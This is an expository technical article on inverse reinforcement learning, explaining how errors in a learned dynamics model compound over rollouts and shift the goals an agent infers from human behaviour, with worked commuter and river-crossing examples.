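# How errors in learned world models distort the goals an agent attributes to humans

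## Inferring goals from behaviour with a learned model of the world

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers what someone wants from what they do. It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts with a goal, written as a number to maximise, and looks for behaviour that achieves it. Ng and Russell introduced IRL to machine learning in 2000, more than a decade after economists began working on a closely related method, dynamic discrete choice. IRL suits goals that people can show more easily than they can write down. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) give Google Maps as the largest published application they know of. A team there fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips, and recommendations based on it improved route quality by 16–24%.

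Inferring people's goals from their behaviour requires a model of what their actions bring about. For example, an agent that concludes that a driver dislikes hills assumes where the hills are and how long the flat route takes. A model learned from data is partly wrong, and its errors can cause the agent to misjudge what people want.

### A walk to work

Ana, a hypothetical commuter, leaves her flat at 8:20 and has to be at work by nine. At the corner she can take the main road or the river path. The standard mathematical model of choices like hers is the Markov decision process.

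The *state* s is everything about the situation that bears on what happens next: the corner she is standing on, the time, whether it is raining. An *action* a is something she can do there, such as turning on to the river path. The *transition function* T(s'|s,a) gives the probability of each next state s' once she has acted. A *policy* π(a|s) gives the probability that she takes each action in each state, so it describes her behaviour and is silent about her reasons. Her goal enters through the *reward function* R, which puts a number on states, actions or transitions: so much for arriving on time, something off for traffic noise. A *discount* γ between 0 and 1 shrinks each reward for every step it lies in the future. The *value* V(s) is the total discounted reward she can expect from state s onwards, and Q(s,a) is that total if she begins with action a:

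Q(s,a) = Σ T(s'|s,a) · [R(s,a,s') + γV(s')]

The sum runs over every possible next state. Each state contributes the reward for reaching it plus the discounted value of being there, weighted by its probability. In IRL, the observer sees π, takes the rest as known or estimates it separately, and solves for R.

### From goal to behaviour

Solving for R requires a behavioural model, which is an assumed rule for how a person's reward function produces their actions. The simplest rule is that people always take the best action, but this is too brittle for real people. If Ana takes the river route for months and then takes the road one morning, the rule implies that she is exactly indifferent between the two.

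The usual repair is to assume that she is *Boltzmann-rational*:

π(a|s) ∝ exp(βQ(s,a))

The person is more likely to choose better actions, but she sometimes chooses worse ones. The number β sets how strongly she favours better actions. At β = 0 she picks at random, and as β grows she approaches perfect choice. At β = 1, she is about 2.7 times as likely to choose an action as one whose Q is one unit lower.

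*Maximum causal entropy*, the other common model, has the same exponential form but a different Q. The person maximises reward plus a bonus for keeping her choices random (entropy), and the value of a next state becomes V(s') = (1/β) log Σ exp(βQ(s',a')), summed over the actions available there. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) explains the bonus as a way to treat a person's lapses as random mistakes, so that every observed sequence of actions keeps some probability. The word "causal" means that the bonus counts only the randomness in her choices, given what she has seen so far. If it also counted the randomness of the world, the model would favour uncertain outcomes, and Ana would have a reason to catch a bus because it is unreliable.

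In the strict Boltzmann model, Ana scores each action as if she will choose perfectly from the next step on. Under maximum causal entropy, the score already accounts for her later imperfect choices. Papers do not always keep the two names distinct. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) calls a person Boltzmann-rational but computes the Q values using maximum causal entropy.

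Economists derive the maximum-entropy formula differently. They assume that Ana always takes the best action, but that on any given day she has small private reasons, such as a sore heel or a friend to meet, that the observer cannot see. Rawat and Rust show that if those reasons follow a Gumbel distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped, her choices look exactly like the ones above. They find this explanation easier to believe than one in which Ana values entropy, since it is unclear why anyone should care how random their own policy is.

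### Why the transition function matters

Under either model, behaviour reveals only differences in Q, because the log odds between two actions equal β times the difference in their Q values, which depend on T.

Suppose Ana takes the river path on three mornings in four. With β = 1, the river path's Q must then exceed the road's by log 3, or about 1.1. Suppose also that the observer already knows being late reduces her reward by 10. We can ignore the discount, which hardly matters over half an hour. In reality the road makes her late 30% of the time and the river path 10%, so lateness reduces her expected reward by 3 on the road and by 1 on the river path. Punctuality alone therefore favours the river path by 2. Since she favours it by only 1.1 overall, she must otherwise like it less than the road by 0.9, perhaps because it is muddy.

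If the observer's world model instead predicts that the road, too, makes Ana late only 10% of the time, the river loses its punctuality advantage. The observer then attributes the whole 1.1 to taste and concludes that Ana enjoys the river. The inferred taste has changed sign, although the mornings and the behavioural model are the same. The faulty prediction was about the road, the option she mostly turned down. Inferring a goal from an action requires predicting what both the action and its alternatives would cause.

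Data are also scarce for the alternatives. Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, point out that demonstrations show only desired behaviour in desired states, which is often too little for an accurate transition model. In the survey *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the simplest learned model is a table built from counts. Each entry is how often s' followed action a in state s, divided by how often the person took a in s. If Ana has never walked the road in the rain, that entry is zero over zero. A neural network would still produce a number, extrapolated from other streets and other weather. This kind of uncertainty is called *epistemic uncertainty*, and more data would remove it, unlike the ordinary randomness of traffic.

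### Many rewards, one behaviour

Even a perfect transition function would not determine a unique reward. Rawat and Rust give a simple example in which the reward for each action is the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it. Under maximum causal entropy with β = 1, this reward fits any behaviour perfectly, but it explains Ana's walk by the river only as a liking for whatever she does.

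A more important source of ambiguity is *potential shaping*, which assigns every place on the map a number Φ, adds that number to Ana's reward when she arrives there, and subtracts it when she leaves. The new reward is R(s,a,s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s). If the bridge has a Φ of 5, Ana seems to love stepping on to the bridge and hate stepping off it. Over a whole walk the additions and subtractions cancel, except for the subtraction at her starting place, which is the same whichever way she goes. None of her choices change, so nobody can work out from them which of the two rewards she has.

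*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) describes exactly how much ambiguity remains when the behavioural model and transition function are right and the data are unlimited. For both the Boltzmann-rational and the maximum causal entropy model, behaviour determines the reward up to potential shaping and S'-redistribution, which moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the average the same. For example, if a bus passenger has even odds of getting a seat, a reward of −4 for standing and 0 for sitting predicts the same behaviour as a reward of −2 for either. If the person always acts optimally, the ambiguity is wider still, because the observer learns only which action is best, not by how much.

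This ambiguity is distinct from model error, though the two are easy to confuse. When the transition function is right, the true reward is among those that fit the observed behaviour, which *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) calls the *feasible set*, and the other rewards in the set lead to the same behaviour in the same world. When the transition function is wrong, the set will usually exclude the true reward, as it did when the observer misjudged the road. Recording more of Ana's choices solves neither problem if the world model stays the same. Other kinds of evidence can reduce the ambiguity. Rawat and Rust cite a 2021 proof by Cao and colleagues that watching someone in two environments with sufficiently different transition laws determines the reward up to a constant.

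The two problems do interact when the world changes after the inference. In the bus example, the two descriptions of Ana's tastes make the same predictions only when the odds of a seat are even. Skalse and colleagues prove a stronger version of this. Wherever the old and new transition functions differ, one can pick any expected value in the new environment and find a reward that has it and still fits the old behaviour perfectly. Their proof needs rewards that depend on the next state, but writing rewards over states and actions alone does not remove the difficulty. Rawat and Rust show that the shaping term then includes an average over the old transition probabilities, so it stops cancelling once they change. When the reward includes the next state explicitly, potential shaping by itself is harmless under any transition function.

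### Forward, backward and inverse models

Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, finds the term "world model" applied to everything from learned simulators to video generators, and defines it broadly as a learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that supports understanding, prediction or decisions. Goal inference needs a narrower kind of world model called a dynamics model, which is a learned model of how states change when someone acts. Dynamics models can be forward or backward, and two other models with confusingly similar names often appear alongside them.

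| Model | Given | Predicts | On Ana's walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward model | current state and action | next state | She turns on to the river path at 8:25. Where is she at 8:35? |
| Backward model | current state and the action that led to it | previous state | She is at the bridge after ten minutes on the river path. Where was she before? |
| Inverse policy | current state | the action that led to it | She is at the bridge. Which way did she come? |
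| Inverse dynamics model | two successive states | the action between them | She was at the corner and is now at the bridge. What did she do? |

Forward models are by far the most common, and the sum in Q requires one. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* treats the backward model and the inverse policy as one thing, a map from a state to the earlier states and actions that could have produced it. Lindner and colleagues separate them because they reconstruct a person's past by alternating the two, and they call the backward model "inverse environment dynamics". That name is close to "inverse dynamics", which in classical robotics means computing the forces or torques that will produce a given trajectory, as *CF-JEPA* (2026) describes it. In machine learning, "inverse dynamics" usually means inferring actions from observations, for instance to label the actions in a video. Several actions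 may be compatible with the same two states, so *Physical AI* (2026) says such a model should give either a distribution over actions or an explicit criterion for choosing among them. Even a flawless inverse dynamics model would not be enough for IRL, because it recovers what Ana did but not what the other route would have led to.

A correct forward model describes how the world works regardless of who is acting in it, whereas a backward model or an inverse policy also depends on where people tend to start and what they tend to do. In an example from Lindner and colleagues, Alice is leaving San Francisco airport, and the flight one should imagine she took depends on whether she set out from New York or Tokyo.

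### Whose mistake is it?

Suppose an agent wrongly concludes that Ana loves the river. Its world model may be wrong, as above, because it underestimates the delays on the road. Or its world model may be accurate and Ana may be mistaken, because she has not heard that the roadworks ended last week. Or Ana and the agent may both be right about the streets, but she walks by the river out of habit without comparing routes, so the agent's model of her behaviour is wrong. These errors all lead to the same false conclusion but need quite different remedies.

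Standard IRL uses one transition function for both the agent's model of the world and the person's beliefs about it. Economists call the assumption that people's beliefs match the real probabilities *rational expectations*, and Rawat and Rust consider it a strong one. Herman and colleagues modelled the person's believed dynamics and the real dynamics separately, and estimated both together with the reward. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, built a method around these believed dynamics, which they call *subjective dynamics*. They cite a classic finding that people's intuitions about thrown objects are closer to Aristotelian impetus theory than to Newton's mechanics, which is good reason to expect believed and real dynamics to differ.

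*Misspecification* is the general term for a mismatch between what an inference method assumes and how the data arose. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) describes a person whose true reward R* produces behaviour through some rule g, while the method assumes a rule f and infers a reward R' that satisfies f(R') = g(R*). Because f includes a transition function, a wrong world model is also a form of misspecification. *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023), Skalse and Abate's summary of that work for AIhub, reports that none of the standard behavioural models is robust to wrong dynamics, although the Boltzmann-rational model tolerates a fair amount of misspecification of other kinds.

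From here on, the subject is error in the agent's own world model. Mistaken beliefs and bad behavioural models matter mainly because they can produce the same symptoms. The world model is the only one of the three that engineers can check without knowing anything about Ana's mind, by comparing its predictions with what happens. Those predictions may look accurate over a single step, but Ana's walk has many steps, and to predict where it ends, a forward model has to take its own earlier predictions as input.

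## How forward models accumulate error over long predictions

Suppose the agent's forward model predicts where Ana will be half a minute from now. To predict where she will be in 25 minutes, the agent has to run the model 50 times, starting each run from the previous prediction. If the first prediction is off by ten metres, the second starts ten metres from where she really is and adds an error of its own. The error in the fiftieth prediction depends on the size of the new errors and on how much later steps enlarge or shrink the earlier ones.

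### The compounding-error bound

Let e(t) be the distance between her predicted and real positions after t steps, and let ε be the largest mistake the model makes in one step from a correct starting point. Let L be the largest factor by which one step can stretch the gap between two starting points, which mathematicians call the Lipschitz constant. Then

e(t+1) ≤ L·e(t) + ε

The first term is the old error after the step has stretched or shrunk it, and the second is the new error. A step shrinks gaps where paths converge, as when every street leads to the same bridge. It stretches them where paths part, as when a few metres at a junction decide which street Ana takes. If the rollout starts from her true position, the bound is ε after one step, ε(1 + L) after two and ε(1 + L + L²) after three. After H steps the series adds up to

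e(H) ≤ ε(L^H − 1)/(L − 1)

or simply εH when L = 1.

L can describe either the learned model or the real world, and the choice determines where ε has to hold. Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018) prove both versions in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, for random as well as deterministic transitions. If L describes the learned model, the model's outputs from the predicted and real positions differ by at most L times the previous error. The model's error from the real position is added to this, so ε has to hold on the states Ana actually visits. If L describes the real world, the same limit applies to what would really happen from the two positions. The added error is then the model's error from the predicted position, so ε has to hold on the states in the model's own rollout. If ε holds in every state, one can use whichever L is smaller.

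Engineers usually know the one-step error ε only from recorded behaviour, which consists of real states. They can therefore use only the version of the bound with the learned model's Lipschitz constant L, which can be much larger than that of the real street dynamics.

With ε = 0.01, which is ten metres if the unit is a kilometre, the bound comes to:

| Steps | L = 0.9 | L = 1 | L = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
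| 10 | 0.07 | 0.1 | 0.16 |
| 50 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 11.6 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 1 | 1,378 |

After ten steps the bounds for the three cases are similar, so it is hard to tell from a short test which case applies. After 50 steps they are 100 metres, 500 metres and 11.6 kilometres. Ana cannot walk 11.6 kilometres in 25 minutes, so the last figure is no longer informative. The bound is exact for deterministic linear models, but elsewhere it can be very loose because L is the largest stretch anywhere on the map. Asadi and colleagues give the example of a grid with obstacles, where two walkers stand on neighbouring squares and a wall blocks one of them. The gap between them grows from one square to two, so L is 2 for the whole grid, even though most steps don't widen the gap.

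### The simulation lemma

Distance is a poor measure of error when the states are things like "caught the bus" and "missed the bus". For stochastic environments with discrete states, the standard result is the *simulation lemma*, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002. If every reward and transition probability in two worlds agree to within a small enough α, the value of any policy differs between them by no more than a chosen tolerance. The required α is of the order of (tolerance/(N·T·G))², where N is the number of states, T the number of steps and G the largest total reward possible in T steps. Doubling the number of steps therefore requires α to be at least four times smaller.

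Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state the form now in general use. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and ε_R is the largest error in them. For each state, one adds up the absolute differences between the real and predicted probabilities of every next state, and ε_T is the largest such total. The value of any fixed policy is then wrong by at most

ε_R/(1 − γ) + γε_T/(2(1 − γ)²)

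An observer who tests a candidate reward function for Ana uses the same rewards in both worlds, so ε_R is zero and only the second term matters. Suppose γ is 0.99 and the model moves 1% of the probability to the wrong next state at every step, so ε_T = 0.02. The bound is then 99, which is almost useless because the largest possible value is 100. With 2% misplaced, the bound is 198, more than the range of possible values.

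Lobel and Parr trace this to double counting. The usual proof charges the model for a fresh ε_T at every step, including on probability that it has already sent to the wrong place. They track the overlap between the real and predicted distributions instead. At least a fraction (1 − ε_T/2) of it survives each step, so in the example 60% is still in the right place after 50 steps. Their bound is

1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R)/(1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2))

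which gives 49.7 where the usual one gives 99, and 66 where it gives 198. Nobody can improve on it, because Lobel and Parr construct a pair of worlds whose values differ by exactly this much. In the real one, a person stays for ever in a rewarding state. In the model, she has a small chance at each step of falling into a worthless one. This has the same effect as a heavier discount, about 0.98 in place of 0.99, so anything she does for a distant payoff looks less worthwhile than it is.

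With correct rewards and no discounting, the usual bound on the error in predicted total reward over H steps is ε_T·H(H − 1)/4, and the tight bound is H − (2/ε_T)(1 − (1 − ε_T/2)^H). For 50 steps and ε_T = 0.02, these are 12.3 and 10.5, out of a possible 50. Neither bound grows exponentially with H, because running two probability distributions through the same transition function never reduces their overlap. Existing error therefore isn't multiplied at each step, as it can be when L is above 1.

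The drawback of measuring error by overlap is that it ignores distance. Asadi and colleagues describe a world where each step moves an object left or right by a fixed length, and a model that has the length slightly wrong. The predicted outcomes never coincide with the real ones, so the model's error is the maximum possible when measured by overlap, even if the model is off by only a centimetre. The recurrence is therefore the more useful of the two bounds for positions and speeds.

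### Why the one-step error does not stay constant

Both bounds use a single value for the one-step error in every state. In a learned model, this error varies from state to state, and rollouts tend to drift toward states where it is large.

Some of the variation comes from sparse data. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) mapped its models' uncertainty across benchmark datasets and found it very uneven even within the data, low for common situations and high for rare ones. For Ana, rare situations include most of what happens on the main road.

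Drift then moves the rollout outside the training data. *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model* (Asadi, Kim and colleagues, 2019) describes how a one-step model can produce a "fake" input, a state that cannot occur, and then has to predict what follows from it. A few slightly wrong steps might put Ana in the middle of the river. No recording shows how people walk on from there, so the network's next output could be almost anything. Errors can then grow quickly even where the real dynamics would not amplify them much, because ε itself is rising.

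The usual training method does nothing to prevent errors from accumulating. It gives the model a real state and penalises the difference between the predicted and actual next states, so the model never trains on its own output. *Multiplayer Interactive World Models with Representation Autoencoders* (2026) identifies the same mismatch as the source of drift in video models, which train on clean frames and then run on generated ones. Training on short rollouts helps only up to a point, since an objective that covers 20 steps cannot penalise a failure that begins at step 40. *LongForcing* (2026) makes this argument formally and also measures the drift. In its video model, the deviation kept growing past the length used in training, and it grew in a consistent direction. This is a problem for goal inference because averaging over many rollouts removes random error but not a consistent bias.

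Finally, a model may be unable to represent the real dynamics however much data it gets, because it is too small or its input lacks part of the state. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, give the hypothetical case of a robot whose internal state loses the position of a hidden obstacle. The model then predicts a clear path, and more accurate physics would not correct the error.

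### What decides the shape of the error

Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022) varied these factors separately in *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models* to find out which matter most. Their main test bed was an artificial system whose state is three numbers. The next state is A times the current state, plus B times the action, plus a little noise. They set all the eigenvalues of A, which engineers call *poles*, to a single value ρ. Disturbances eventually die out when ρ is below 1 and grow when it is above 1. The other entries of A and B were random. For each ρ, they trained small neural networks on 100 trajectories and measured the squared error at every step of rollouts on 100 new ones.

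For stable systems, the error fell over a short horizon and then settled instead of compounding. As ρ approached 1, accuracy quickly got worse, and above 1 the error grew too fast to plot. These results also show how loose the worst-case bound can be. Even when ρ was 0.5, a single step could stretch some gaps well beyond their original size, so L was often above 1, yet the error still settled.

Most other factors mattered much less:

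- Going from 3 to 81 state variables did not speed up the growth, provided that the rows of A stayed the same size.
- Networks with 32 units per layer did almost as well as much larger ones, and data beyond the first ten trajectories added little.
- More noise raised the overall level of error, sometimes steeply, but did not make predictions diverge faster.
- The effect of actions came second to unstable poles. B changed with every trajectory, so no network could learn what an action would do, and removing the actions cut the error about a hundredfold.

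Lambert and colleagues conclude that the system's own dynamics affect the shape and size of the error more than any other factor. That ranking partly reflects the ranges they chose. The typical size of the state rose from about 0.01 at the most stable setting to 700,000 at the least stable, and no choice of network could have had as large an effect. Network size may also matter more in a nonlinear system. On simulated robots (a balancing pole, a reaching arm and a quadrotor), the type of model mattered, but no type was consistently best.

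In their main tests, the rollout used the actions that the real controller had taken. In a side experiment, the controller instead chose each action from the *predicted* state, and the error rose about tenfold on all three simulated robots. Inferring Ana's goals from her Q values is like the side experiment, because the value of turning on to the road depends on her later actions, which she would choose from states that exist only in the rollout. Most papers report accuracy on replayed actions, so their figures are likely to overstate how accurate a model will be when used for IRL.

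### When growth is exponential

Papers often describe compounding error as exponential or multiplicative. *World Models* (2026), a survey, says small inaccuracies accumulate "multiplicatively over the rollout horizon", without stating any conditions. The recurrence supports this only when L is above 1. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) works out that case, in which the bound after k steps is a constant times L^k, minus another constant. Once the first term dominates, the logarithm of the bound rises in a straight line with slope log L. This suggests plotting the error on a logarithmic scale to check whether the line is straight.

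Error grows exponentially in some current models. *SmallWorlds* (2025) compared four world models in simple isolated environments. The error of MoSim, which predicts each state only from the one before, started low and then rose exponentially. The errors of the other three changed much less as the horizon grew. On a task with a spinning object, the error fell, probably because the object came to rest and became easy to predict.

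Prediction error cannot keep growing exponentially if the system and the predictions both stay within a limited region, because the error cannot exceed the region's width. Lambert and colleagues tested the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos in which tiny differences grow exponentially but the state keeps circling near two points. The prediction error rose and then oscillated at roughly the distance between those points. They warn that in most of their simulations, the predictions were already useless for control when the error levelled off. Similarly, the observer's error about Ana's location has stopped growing by the time the model places her at a random spot in the city.

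A flat error curve can also mean that the model's predictions have lost detail. *Sign-Constrained Intervention Effects for Domain-Generalizable ICU World Models* (2026) ran models of intensive-care patients for eight steps on their own predictions, with the recorded drug doses as actions. The error of its own model, PhysioWorld, rose by about a fifth, from 8.52 to 10.28. A comparison method called CORAL also had a nearly flat curve, but only because its predictions had collapsed towards the average patient and varied less than half as much as they should have. Two other methods made predictions that varied far too much, and only their errors diverged. An error curve should therefore be reported with a second measure, such as the spread of the predictions.

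### How far rollouts hold up now

Rollouts published in 2025 and 2026 range from eight steps to several hundred. The number of usable steps depends on the system and on what the last step is used for.

Video models preserve the general scene for longer than its details. *Nano World Models* (2026) gave a model four real frames from the shooting game Counter-Strike and had it generate 46 more, one at a time. The layout and camera movement survived, but weapons and textures slowly went wrong. The measured error rose gradually, and using more computation per frame lowered it throughout. Over longer predictions, the results depend on the training. *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026) replayed 100 steps of robot manipulation through three *latent* world models, which predict a compressed code and then turn it back into images. The three models'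 predictions looked similar early on. By step 100, a baseline without training on its own rollouts was badly corrupted in all three examples from one benchmark, while models with such training held up better. The comparison was made by eye on only six examples, so it is suggestive at best.

*WorldCycle* (2026) tests longer predictions, of 125, 253 and 381 frames. Many of its camera movements end where they began, so the last frame should match the first, and any difference is accumulated error. This comparison doesn't require a recording of the correct outcome, so it is useful for routes that nobody has filmed.

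A model can produce convincing pictures and still be wrong about the consequences of actions. *Nano World Models* also reports that some of its latent models were bad at planning because their training did not make them use the actions enough. Such a model might predict much the same sharp, plausible street scene whether Ana took the road or the river path, so it would not help explain her choice.

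Prediction horizons are hard to compare across systems because some futures are harder to predict than others, even from perfect inputs. *SkyJEPA* (2026) isolates the effect of compounding by dividing a model's rollout error by the error the same model makes when it gets the real preceding states. By this measure, its latent model for quadrotors compounded error less over long horizons than the baseline did. The ratio can start below 1, so only its long-run trend means much. Steps are also a poor unit for comparing horizons. On a real 27-gram quadrotor, Lambert and colleagues got better predictions at the lower of two sampling rates, although each step then covered more time.

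The longest rollouts come from reinforcement learning, where they are used to train a policy. Ni and colleagues routinely use 64 to 512 steps and set new records on 7 of 33 datasets. They stop a rollout as soon as the predictions of an ensemble of models diverge too much, and they normalise the activity inside the network to keep it stable. *Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks* (2025) passes 100 steps by predicting the result of a whole block of actions at once, so fewer predictions are fed back into the model. These rollouts are much longer than the 20 to 30 steps that Lambert and colleagues found typical of planning in 2022. But they only show that long rollouts can help train a policy, which requires less accuracy than predicting the 512th state correctly.

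### Multi-step training and short rollouts

If a model never trains on its own output, the direct remedy is a *multi-step loss*, which runs the model on its own predictions during training and penalises errors across the whole rollout. Sodhani, Goyal and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Powerful Policies by Using Consistent Dynamics Model*, tried an early variant that compared summaries of imagined and real sequences, and reported better performance on seven simulated control tasks and four Atari games. *Rollout-Decoded Reconstruction for Long-Horizon Prediction in Latent World Models* (2026) extends the idea to the decoder, the part of a latent model that turns codes back into observations. The decoder normally trains only on codes near real observations, so it can fail when the codes drift during a long rollout. Training it on rollouts kept predictions of a chaotic system accurate for longer.

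Training a model on multi-step predictions slows the compounding of error but does not stop it. In *Offline Robotic World Model*, Li, Krause and Hutter (2025) trained a model of a four-legged robot with 32 steps of history and an eight-step loss, which covers 0.16 seconds at 50 steps a second. The error still grew once the model was running on its own predictions.

Another approach is to predict several steps ahead directly, without feeding predictions back into the model. The 2019 model of Asadi and colleagues has a separate function for each horizon, all starting from the same real state. Their error bound for the usual one-step model counts an early error again at every later step, while their bound for the direct model counts each horizon's error once. With rollouts of up to eight steps on three standard control problems, the direct model matched or beat the one-step model. Some newer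 systems generate the entire sequence together, and *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested one on nine tasks. Policies trained with a one-step model got clearly worse as its rollouts grew from one step to five, whereas those trained with the whole-sequence model maintained their performance at 31 steps.

The drawback of direct prediction is that it gives the model more to learn. Somalwar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Efficiency of Single- and Multi-step Models for Forecasting and Control*, analyzed the trade-off for linear systems. If the full state is observed, the ordinary one-step model has lower error once there are enough data. Both models' errors shrink in proportion to 1/N for N data points, but part of the direct model's error is larger by a factor of H. If some of the state is hidden and the model doesn't account for this, direct prediction can be much less biased.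 An agent that watches people nearly always lacks part of the state, such as Ana's sore heel, so the second case seems more relevant to goal inference, as far as results for linear systems carry over.

The remaining option is to keep rollouts short. A common method in reinforcement learning starts them from recorded states, at any point in a trajectory, and stops after a few steps. The first input is then always right and H is small, so even an L of 1.1 does little harm. But the agent still needs a value estimate, usually a learned one, to cover what happens after the rollout stops. Ni and colleagues point out that this estimate is often the more biased part and has a weight of γ^H in the total. With γ = 0.99, a five-step rollout leaves it at 95% of full weight, and a 256-step rollout leaves it at 8%. If the agent stops its rollout when Ana reaches the bridge, it avoids the errors of the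 last fifteen minutes, but it still has to estimate whether she gets to work on time.

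## How a wrong prediction becomes a wrong goal

An agent that infers goals with a faulty world model usually still finds a reward function that explains the human's behaviour perfectly, because the inferred reward shifts to compensate for the model's error. A short calculation gives the size and direction of that shift.

### The reward that absorbs the error

Suppose a Boltzmann-rational person knows the true transition function P, and the agent watching her has learned a different one, P̂. Her reward is R, and Q and V are her values in the real world. Her choices reveal β times the differences in Q between the actions in each state. They therefore fix Q up to a term for each state, a number that is the same for every action there. Set that number to zero for the moment. The agent then needs a reward R̂ that produces the same Q inside its own world model:

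R̂(s,a) + γ Σ P̂(s'|s,a) V(s') = R(s,a) + γ Σ P(s'|s,a) V(s')

The same V appears on both sides because V depends only on Q. It is the highest Q in the state or, under maximum causal entropy, the soft version of that maximum. Rearranging gives

R̂(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ Σ (P − P̂)(s'|s,a) V(s')

The added term exactly equals the difference between what the person expects from an action and what she would expect under the agent's model. The agent attributes all of this difference to her preferences.

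R̂ is one of many rewards that fit the person's behaviour under P̂. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) describes the whole set for maximum causal entropy. For any behaviour that gives every action some probability, any transition function, and any assignment of values to states, exactly one reward produces that behaviour with those values. When the transition function is P̂, R̂ is the reward that goes with the person's real values, and the others differ from it by potential shaping under P̂. Only in special cases does any reward in the set equal the true reward.

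Because this theorem holds for *any* transition function, an unrestricted reward can fit the behaviour perfectly even when the world model is badly wrong, so a perfect fit is no evidence that the model is right. Cao and colleagues explain this by counting. With n states and k actions, the reward consists of nk numbers, but the behaviour supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the action probabilities in each state must add up to 1.

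If the model is too optimistic about an action, P̂ puts too much probability on valuable states, so the added term is negative and the agent infers that the human dislikes the action. If the model is too pessimistic, the term is positive and the agent infers that the human likes it. Confusing two states of equal value has no effect. Multiplying the 20 percentage points of misplaced probability by the lateness penalty of 10 gives the shift of 2 in Ana's inferred taste for the river.

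The term also scales with V, so a small error matters a great deal when the stakes are high.

### A ford and a bridge

A hiker wants to cross a river, and reaching the far bank is worth 10 to her. She can wade across at a ford, which gets her across half the time and otherwise leaves her with nothing. Or she can walk to a bridge, which always gets her across, but the effort of the walk subtracts 4. She neither likes nor dislikes wading itself. With β = 1 and no discount, the ford is worth 5 and the bridge 6, so she takes the bridge 73% of the time.

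The agent knows how much the hiker values the far bank and the bridge, and is trying to infer how she feels about fording. Its world model predicts that fording succeeds 90% of the time, which would make it worth 9. A hiker with no feelings about wading would then ford 95% of the time, but this one does so only 27% of the time. The agent can explain this only if she assigns fording itself a value of −4, which reduces the option's total value from 9 to 5. The formula gives the same result, (0.5 − 0.9) × 10 = −4.

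The agent would still be wrong if the hiker had no lapses and always took the better option. It could then conclude only that her dislike of fording is greater than 3, which rules out the true value of zero.

### Why more demonstrations do not remove the error

The number of demonstrations does not appear in the formula. With more crossings, the agent estimates more precisely how often she takes the bridge, so it becomes more certain of the wrong answer. Its estimate of her distaste is 4, with a standard error of about 0.23 after 100 crossings and about 0.02 after 10,000.

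Demonstrations can also correct the world model, because each crossing by the ford shows whether the ford worked. Cao and colleagues point out that if every action keeps recurring in every state, counts converge on both the person's policy and the true transition probabilities. An agent that retrains its world model on what it sees will therefore correct its estimate of this ford's success rate fairly quickly. After 25 fordings, which take about 93 crossings, the standard error of the success rate is 0.1, which makes the inferred taste uncertain by 1.

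Retraining works worst for the actions that people avoid most. With β = 1, a person takes an action that is 5 units worse than the alternative about once in 150 choices, so collecting 25 examples would take nearly 4,000 choices. Until then, a neural network has to extrapolate. Estimates from simple counts are too high about as often as they are too low, so their errors roughly cancel across many rivers, but extrapolation errors may all be in the same direction. A network trained mainly on the fords that people were willing to use will tend to overrate the others and attribute people's avoidance of them to distaste. This error is hard to spot because distaste is a plausible reason to avoid a ford.

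### When the two errors stop cancelling

As long as the agent keeps both its wrong model and its wrong reward, it predicts the hiker's choices perfectly. It assigns a value of 5 to the ford and 6 to the bridge, and predicts that the hiker will take the bridge 73% of the time.

Control engineers use this cancellation on purpose. In *Data-driven Economic NMPC using Reinforcement Learning*, Gros and Zanon (2019) study controllers that plan ahead with a model, carry out the first step and then plan again. They prove that a controller with the wrong model can still follow the best policy for the real system exactly, if its costs are altered in the right way and the values stay finite along the model's rollouts. Their altered cost is the formula above with costs in place of rewards, and they learn it from data without working out the model's error. This works for a controller, which only has to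 behave well, but it is a problem for an agent trying to learn what someone values, because the number it learns is correct only in combination with a particular faulty model.

Suppose engineers give the agent a perfect world model but keep its inferred reward. It then values the ford at −4 + 5 = 1 and the bridge at 6, so it predicts that the hiker will take the bridge 99% of the time. Suppose instead that stepping stones make the ford completely safe and the agent learns this. It values the ford at −4 + 10 = 6, the same as the bridge, and predicts an even split, but the real hiker values the ford at 10 and uses it 98% of the time.

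| | How often the hiker takes the bridge | Prediction with the inferred reward and the old model | Prediction with the inferred reward and a correct model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford works half the time | 73% | 73% | 99% |
| Ford made safe | 2% | 73% | 50% |

In the first row, a better world model makes the agent worse at predicting behaviour, so an engineer who tracks only predictive accuracy might well reject the improvement. The second row matters more if the agent acts for the hiker. An agent that rates the two crossings equally may send her over the bridge, leaving her worse off by 4.

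Work on *reward transfer*, which infers a reward in one environment and uses it in another, deals with the same difficulty. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates the error in the new environment into two parts, one from estimating the new transitions and one from the transferred reward. If the agent infers the reward first and then plans with it, errors from the first environment have a first-order effect in the second, meaning they carry over roughly in proportion. Planning for the new environment while still learning from the old one can reduce this effect.

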